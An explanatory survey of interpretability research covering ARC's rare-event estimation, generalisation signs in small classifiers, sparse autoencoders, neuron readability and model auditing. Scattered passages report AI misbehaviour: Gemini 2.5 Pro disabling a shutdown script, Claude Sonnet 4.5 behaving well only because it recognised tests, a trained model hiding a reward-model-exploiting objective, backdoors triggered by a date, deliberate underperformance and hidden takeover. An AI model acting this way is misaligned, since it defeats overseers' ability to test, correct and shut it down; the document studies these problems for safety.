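In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025), ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour in a test, people would have to write documents that convinced the model it was 2032. Someone who could find the branch inside the network would not need such documents. Hilton also reported experiments on estimating the probability of outputs rarer than 1 in 100,000 in transformers with one to four layers. The best method that used the network's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate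 for favouring those inputs.

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the XOR one. Its mechanistic method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, a weighted sum of many random values roughly follows a bell curve, and applying a ReLU to a standard bell curve gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method tracks averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with finer departures from the bell curve.

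On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured by arithmetic operations. Its advantage was greatest for rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, its typical error was under 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. The method does worse as networks get deeper, and its most elaborate versions performed worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. It also often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

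The networks with four hidden layers have 327,680 weights, over 750 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC cannot explain, so size alone does not account for the small network's difficulty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes much of the difficulty to training, which can make specific, subtle departures from the bell curve important even though the method would ignore them. The AlgZoo network is also recurrent, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their weights are random, because every step reuses the same weights.

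ARC hopes to handle trained networks by building up the explanation during training and updating it whenever the weights change. This might also catch backdoors that nobody could find in the finished weights, because the explanation would record them as they formed. The approach is still mostly a plan. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

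### Attempts since January 2026

As of August 2026, no one had publicly demonstrated a method that meets the 432-parameter AlgZoo challenge. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as "surprisingly difficult to achieve". ARC also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd in 2026, but it uses random networks, so even an excellent entry would leave the AlgZoo challenge open. ARC explains in its announcement that good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries closed on 17 October.

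One reader of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's (2026) account of why he came back to lead the organisation, claims to have solved it. The reader posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly computes the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The summary gives the accuracy as 0.953019 and reports the same figure from sampling. This match is a reason for doubt, because even a million random lists would leave a typical sampling error of about 0.0002. It suggests that both figures came from the same runs. The code is private, and the summary lacks the comparison of error with computation that the challenge requires. In the same discussion, ARC replied to an earlier question that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

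Paul Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

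### Whether safety requires this much

One objection is that ARC's standard is stricter than safety requires. People can measure the 432-parameter network's accuracy by running it, and being unable to deduce the figure does not make the network dangerous. Ruling out one harmful action may only require understanding the parts of a system that could produce it. Partial understanding has also been useful in AlgZoo, where decoding five neurons led to a hand-built design that outperforms the trained network. Christiano's own forecast gives the objection some support. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so they could probably suffice in principle, though he worries that developers will apply them badly.

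The argument for the strict standard is that a rare failure could depend on whatever remains unexplained, and five neurons out of 16 leave plenty of room for one. A numerical test also shows when an explanation is incomplete, whereas a plausible description can seem complete when it is not, as the thousands of valid circuits in small networks show. Sampling is no substitute for the failures that matter most, because testers may never see them. These are good reasons to aim for ARC's standard in systems that could cause a catastrophe, but they do not show that anything less is useless. ARC is more interested in estimating rare events than in understanding for its own sake, and expects that partial success could have practical benefits.

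Meeting the standard might make the network's behaviour more predictable without helping people understand its structure. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, and that an algorithm would use it to calculate probabilities. If a chess program sometimes lost on purpose, people couldn't read this in the explanation, but the calculated chance of winning would fall in those games.

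Someone would also have to choose which probability to calculate. Another reader of Christiano's essay objected that whether an action serves a person's intentions depends on the person and the situation, and that neither is in the weights. In the discussion, ARC suggested estimating the chance that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it. It acknowledged that this would miss a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would not reveal it.

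## Small classifiers whose attention patterns reveal how they will generalise

ARC wants to account for everything that contributes to a network's accuracy. A less demanding approach is to look inside a network for a single sign of how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. This can work even when nobody knows the network's full mechanism, and the sign doesn't have to be part of that mechanism.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

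*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, since revised) describes how a team based at Harvard trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, such as "(())", which is true under both, and "()))", which is false under both.

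The equal-count and nesting rules classify the string ")(" differently. It is true under the equal-count rule because it has one bracket of each type, but false under the nesting rule because it closes a bracket before opening one.

After training, every model labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. The team then gave the models 1,000 strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Sixty-six models labelled all of them true, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 labelled at least 90 per cent of them false, as the nesting rule requires, and many fell in between. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could move a model's score on these strings by more than 90 percentage points. Architecture and training data were therefore not enough to predict a model's behaviour.

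### Reading the attention heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several copies of the attention operation in parallel, called attention heads. These classifiers give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the team measured how each head divided its attention among the brackets at that marker.

They looked for heads that tracked nesting. A bracket is a "violation" if closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the string up to and including that bracket. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other bracket, or if it gives every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. Nearly all such heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations, while a sign-matching head does so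 only when the last bracket is a violation and otherwise attends more to the other brackets.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets so far | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()))" (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Last two brackets | Last two brackets |
| ")(((" (familiar) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | First bracket | Last three brackets |
| ")(" (new) | −1, 0 | First bracket | Second bracket |

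Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent both. The equal-count rule depends only on the final totals, so a model can follow it without tracking violations along the way. The team therefore expected models with hierarchical heads to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

### How well the heads predicted the rule

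Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings false. The absence of a hierarchical head was weaker evidence of how a model would generalise, because 32 per cent of the models that labelled most of the new strings false had none. One-layer models never had hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

The revised paper also tests the forecast on models that the team had set aside. The score is the chance that the forecast ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule above a random one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The forecast based on attention heads scored 0.85, but one that used only each model's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) scored 0.95. The attention heads were more useful for combinations of layer count and weight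 decay that were not used to build the forecasts. For those, the forecast based on heads scored 0.73 and the other scored 0.54.

A third forecaster used 15 general measurements of attention, such as the share that fell on the last tenth of the string. Although none of these measurements referred to nesting, the forecaster scored 0.88 on the random split and 0.75 on unseen settings, slightly better than the one based on the heads. The models' internals clearly contained information about their future behaviour, but forecasting that behaviour didn't require the part people can interpret. The advantage of the heads is that a person can see why they might indicate nesting.

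The team repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each has about 19 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest bracket classifier, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These rules produce different questions from the new sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

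Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. The team reports that 76 per cent of the 59 models with such a head mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences, and that these made up 85 per cent of all the models that did so. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The sign is informative, but predicting the main-clause rule for every model would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

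### A sign that can work against what it predicts

To test whether the bracket classifiers used their hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule, the team disabled the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less, as expected if those heads helped to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads had been making the models follow the rule less, even though they were just as strongly associated with it.

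The table suggests a possible reason. All the new strings have equal counts, so their last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends more to harmless brackets and less to those that show the string is badly nested. The team conjectures that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

An appendix complicates this result. The reversal appears when the team classifies heads by what they do on new strings. When it classifies them by what they do on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, disabling attention tends to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings also become violation-detecting on new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a behaviour while suppressing it, but not that the heads used for the forecast usually do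 so. The paper describes the reversal as "not a general result but a proof of existence". In the question-forming models, disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often had large effects on new strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. The team suggests that models have backup circuits that can take over on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the disabled part is unimportant.

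### Predictive and causally faithful interpretations

An interpretation is causally faithful if the parts it identifies produce the behaviour in the way it describes. An interpretation can be predictive without being causally faithful, which is enough for an instrumentalist but not for a realist. The Harvard team compares this to genetics, where red hair is linked to a person's tolerance of painkillers, but dyeing someone's hair would not change that tolerance.

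In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often confuse correlation with causation. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, on which evidence for one rung does not justify claims about a higher one. If certain internal activity accompanies refusals, a researcher can use it to predict refusals, but must change the activity to show that it affects them. Even that does not establish what the model would have done on one particular prompt if the activity had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers need causal terms to say when a finding will carry over to new conditions.

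The bracket forecast is on the lowest rung, correlation, and it did hold for new strings. But it relied on training many similar models and checking which signs went with which rule, and it became less accurate for unseen training settings. Joshi and colleagues would expect this weakness, since a correlation may disappear when the conditions that produced it change. Correlation can be enough for forecasting within a known population of models, but it is a poor basis for deciding which part of a model to modify.

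### Causal features in a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, present evidence in favour of causal features. They tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out. They altered the prompts in ten ways that made the model less accurate.

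In one task, two people work together, one decides to give something away, and the model must name the other. Earlier research indicated that, as an intermediate step, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose a new prompt mentions Ana and Ben, and Ben is the giver, so the answer is the first name. Huang and colleagues copy the activity that should encode "first" from this prompt into the model while it processes an old prompt about Carla and Dev. If the model now answers "Carla", the transfer has worked. They repeat this with several old prompts, and the more often it works, the more confident they are that the model answers the new prompt correctly.

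This method, called counterfactual simulation, performed best in eight of the ten altered settings. Its score, the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. When the names changed from American to Chinese, it scored 0.997, while the model's confidence in its answers scored at most 0.77. The score of a simple classifier trained on internal activity outside the causal location fell from 0.74 on familiar prompts to 0.54.

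In another task, the model must name a city's country after seeing two examples. When the examples were two Vietnamese cities, counterfactual simulation and the best confidence measure both scored 0.93. When they were two cities in Suriname, the model made many more mistakes and no confidence measure scored above 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

Even so, some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes it easily whether its answer is right or wrong. On multiple-choice exam questions in their usual format, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. Those questions cover many subjects, and the researchers knew only the mechanism for choosing an option, not the reasoning behind each answer.

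### How both results can be true

The Harvard team compares many models, examining them only on familiar inputs, and forecasts which rule each will follow. Huang and colleagues examine one model on each new input and estimate whether its answer is right. If learning to nest tends to produce a sign-matching head as a side effect, the head's presence will distinguish the models that learned to nest, even if it contributes nothing to their answers. But within a single model, a feature that plays no part in the answer is less likely to keep tracking correctness when the inputs change.

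Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model many times on the new input. It could flag a doubtful answer that nobody has checked, but developers cannot use it to identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble. The bracket heads come closer to making that possible.

A direct comparison would measure causal and non-causal features across many models and test which forecast better. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come close in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. In 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, they identified the 1 per cent of internal units that mattered most for sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and measured how much each model relied on the same units for sums in words. Models with more overlap were more accurate on sums written in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58),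 but the correlation for Italian was not statistically significant.

The same units helped to predict individual answers. When a model hardly used them for a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did use them, it was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared methods, the model's uncertainty about its next word fragment predicted correctness about as well as the units did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. The units still added information beyond uncertainty. The researchers have no theory of why the method works or when it should fail.

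Circuits can also help rank image classifiers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scored 48 classifiers on whether each used a stable circuit for each class across image styles and kept the circuits for different classes distinct. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, against 0.58 for the best method that compared only patterns of activity. The scores help someone choose a classifier, but they don't identify which images it will get wrong.

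### What limits these forecasts

An interpretation that fits familiar inputs can mislead people about new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, then simplified the activity that directs their attention. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures but differed considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Studying only the simplified versions would have led people to underestimate the original in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

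Scale is another obstacle. The bracket classifiers have at most about 153,000 parameters, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of frontier models to learn which internal signs go with which behaviour. Huang and colleagues' method doesn't need a population of models, but it does need a known mechanism for each task. Researchers have traced a bracket-counting circuit in transformers trained with most weights set to zero, but ordinary language models are much harder to interpret.

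Both approaches also require someone to know what to look for. The Harvard team designed its experiment around two rules, but 18 of its one-layer models followed a third on the new strings, answering true whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about a quarter of them. The team suspects that the rule was left over from early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar inputs. The researchers found it by looking at the models' answers to the new strings, after the search for hierarchical heads had failed to reveal it.

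## Large language models examined from the inside

Compared with a bracket classifier, a large language model may follow many more rules that nobody has thought to look for. Many researchers have therefore tried to list everything such a model represents, starting with single neurons. They hope to find problems before they appear in the model's behaviour.

### The neuron for cats and cars

In the late 2010s, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Some had clear functions, such as detecting curves. But one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and the researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. When such a neuron is active, an observer cannot tell which of those things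 it is responding to, so its activity is a poor guide to what the network will do next.

The leading explanation was superposition. A feature is anything that a network represents, such as the presence of a car. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that has more features than neurons gives each feature a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Two neurons can hold three features this way:

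| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a cat, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the cat row, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only a cat is present, the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while the same check with the car or tree row gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The next layer can read all three features this way, although neither neuron stands for any one of them. If a car and a cat appear together, each reads as only 0.5, and if all three appear, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

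Larger layers can hold many more patterns than they have neurons, with little interference, because two random patterns across 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 3 per cent. Many different arrangements of these patterns would work about equally well. If networks store features this way, the set of features that activates any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study anything else.

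### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for unpacking them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made it popular by splitting the 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. If x is the list of neuron values at one point in a text, a basic SAE computes:

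f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is a list of feature strengths, much longer than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_d is one feature's pattern, like a row of the table above. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

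These labels can look convincing even when there is little to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warned about explanations that also fit networks with random weights, and SAEs are a clear example. When researchers trained SAEs on random transformers, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish the resulting features from learned ones. One possible reason is that text already has many rarely active features, a structure that a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but a good average score does not show which ones.

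Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then tested whether they helped with practical tasks and reported the results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary classifier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this turned out to be largely false, and that SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team had been measuring its progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed the model's activations, and it realised that it did not know how much a smaller error mattered in practice. In the commentary *Methodological disaster zone*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts mentions a similar failure on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and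 steering concepts in language models, where SAEs lost to simple baselines.

DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority but didn't call them useless. SAEs had helped people discover things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. When researchers can already name a concept, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. Anthropic kept developing SAEs, and the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant.

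### Were the neurons readable all along?

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding evidence, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that people can study neurons directly without decomposing them first.

Cammarata revisits the examples that had convinced him otherwise. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature into a group of dog neurons, and he and Olah had taken this for a way of storing the feature where later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

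His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron covered all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks will cram unrelated things together.

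Cammarata's evidence for language models is more tentative. In 2023 an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, attributed one main job to roughly 90 per cent of neurons and two related jobs to about 7 per cent, leaving 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

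He argues that much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that develop new functions from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, its functions look unrelated. Poor tools cause some of the remaining confusion. A neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions until researchers noticed that the next word in those cases was "boat". A tool that analysed only earlier words had missed this.

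These explanations are plausible, but they depend heavily on judgement. An auditor who can count a shared shape, history or next word as a connection will find connections more often than one who can't. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages change with the threshold for counting something as "one thing". Running the same audit on a network with random weights would show how much of the 90 per cent comes from learning rather than the auditor's ingenuity.

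Two related studies support the milder claim that neurons are more useful than people had assumed. Goodfire reported in a companion post that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks at Anthropic. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

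### What the critics dispute

Critics object more to Cammarata's conclusions than to his observations. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two more replies. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

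Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons for which someone can say what activates them. ARC wants an explanation from which people can calculate what the network does. ARC's researchers described five of the 16 neurons in their 432-parameter network and still could not deduce the network's accuracy. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would be tens of thousands of neurons. Its 32 billion weights mostly determine how neurons and attention heads affect one another, which a list of neuron labels does not show.

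The more basic objection is that labelling a neuron is not enough to predict what a model will do. A label describes when the neuron has been active on text that people have already examined. To forecast behaviour, they also need to know what its activity will cause, including on text unlike any they have seen. Labels alone fall well short of what early work on language model circuits aimed to do, which, as Testingthewaters points out, was to explain unexpected behaviour and perhaps even to anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist.

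### From labels to effects

An experiment in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a feature's label may not predict how suppressing the feature will affect a model's answer. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of its internal features looked almost identical because both were active on the same word of the question, responded to text about green and raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

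The researchers saw the difference between the two features when they looked at which later features each one influenced. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second was connected mostly to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. This suggested a new prediction, that suppressing the second feature would change the model's answer if someone asked for green's code. When the researchers tested this, the model gave the code for blue instead.

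The researchers then tried to measure how much such connections help. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given question when it was suppressed. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for a label. Adding information about later features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature directly made more likely improved it to 0.355.

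There were only ten groups, and the researchers chose them because their features were hard to tell apart. Still, a score of 0.457 is barely better than guessing. The features came from a trained tool and were not single neurons, but people label both in much the same way, so the result is a reason to doubt forecasts of behaviour based on labels alone.

### A counting mechanism and the failure it revealed

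When researchers know a whole mechanism, they can sometimes predict a failure that ordinary testing would be unlikely to find. The best example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a limited line width.

Deciding when to start a new line in fixed-width text is harder for a language model than it sounds, because the model receives word fragments rather than individual characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the lengths of the fragments since the last line break. It stores the total as a position on a curve through the space of possible neuron activity, so that similar totals have similar patterns. Attention heads then compare the total with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. If the lines are 50 characters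 wide and the current one has 44, there is room for 6 more. The model compares this with the length of the word it predicts next, and starts a new line if the word is too long to fit, as "aluminium" would be.

Some of the heads have to find the previous line break so that the count starts in the right place. The researchers checked these heads on other kinds of text and found that they also attended to the marker "@@" in records of changes to computer code. If the heads treated "@@" like a line break, inserting it into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. When the researchers inserted it, the marker drew the heads' attention away from the line break, and the model often failed to start a new line where it should have. They also tested 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and many of those with a large effect also come from code.

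A tester who didn't know the mechanism would have had little reason to put "@@" in the middle of a paragraph. Interpretability researchers hope to make this kind of forecast about dangerous behaviour, but counting characters is much easier to study because there is one correct answer at every point and the researchers could produce as many examples as they wanted. Nobody has worked out a comparable account of what determines whether a large model deceives someone.

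### Behaviour that tests had missed

Partial knowledge of a model can also correct a misleading test. Nanda and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8 per cent.

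That figure shows that the reassuring 0 per cent result depended partly on the model recognising the tests. Testers who studied only its behaviour might have suspected this, but they would have struggled to measure it. The figure does not predict how often the model would misbehave in use, because the tests are artificial and subtracting a pattern may have other effects on the model.

Shone and Dunlap found another case in which behaviour was misleading. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test it with questions. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped to show how. A model that fails the questions may therefore still be able to use the knowledge.

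Knowledge of a model's internals can also explain odd behaviour that people have already observed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) reports that a harmful framing cut a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 100 per cent to 48.1 per cent, and that steering a single feature linked to refusal restored most of the lost accuracy. The model had kept the ability to answer, although its score alone might have suggested otherwise.

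### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether inside access helps people who don't know what is wrong, which none of these cases shows. They trained a model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One document described a bias towards recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. It did not readily disclose this objective.

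Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training documents and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the documents, the game shows that more access helps, but not how much of the advantage came from examining the model's internals.

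In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. They rewarded both copies according to how closely the rebuilt activity matched the original. On an automated benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic had earlier used the same tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6, and it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

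The training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy but does not directly require them to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the audited model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. An auditor can tolerate some false leads if each is easy to check. Certifying a model as safe is harder, because finding no bad thoughts in the descriptions does not prove that the model has none.

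Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, without using generated descriptions. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the modification had implanted. The method requires a copy of the model from before the problem arose, which may not exist if the flaw dates from the original training.

### How much understanding to aim for

These results have divided the field over strategy. The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer models completely. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in April 2025 called people's ignorance of how AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A method that accounted for the whole model could find problems nobody had thought to test for, and no other approach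 offers as much.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to debugging, where knowing why a program fails lets a programmer fix the cause instead of guessing and perhaps fixing only the symptom. Gao also thinks claims that the ambitious programme has failed are overstated, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the network's real computation more closely. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues more generally for optimism, observing that people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, and that biologists lack these advantages with cells but have not given up.

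Nanda and colleagues doubt that full reverse engineering will arrive in time. They think that highly incomplete understanding has already been useful, and they advise researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable proxy task for it and try the simplest methods first. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or shutting down came first. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

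This is a good argument against using elaborate tools for their own sake. But the simpler approach worked because the model wrote down its confusion, and a later section describes evidence that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that measuring every method against behavioural baselines favours whichever method wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post adds that Newton could hardly have planned his work around its eventual uses. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do.

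Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He writes that people need ways to monitor models' internal activity directly, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. He also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, where investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One of the main backers of full understanding therefore now spends less effort on it, though this does not show that the goal is impossible.

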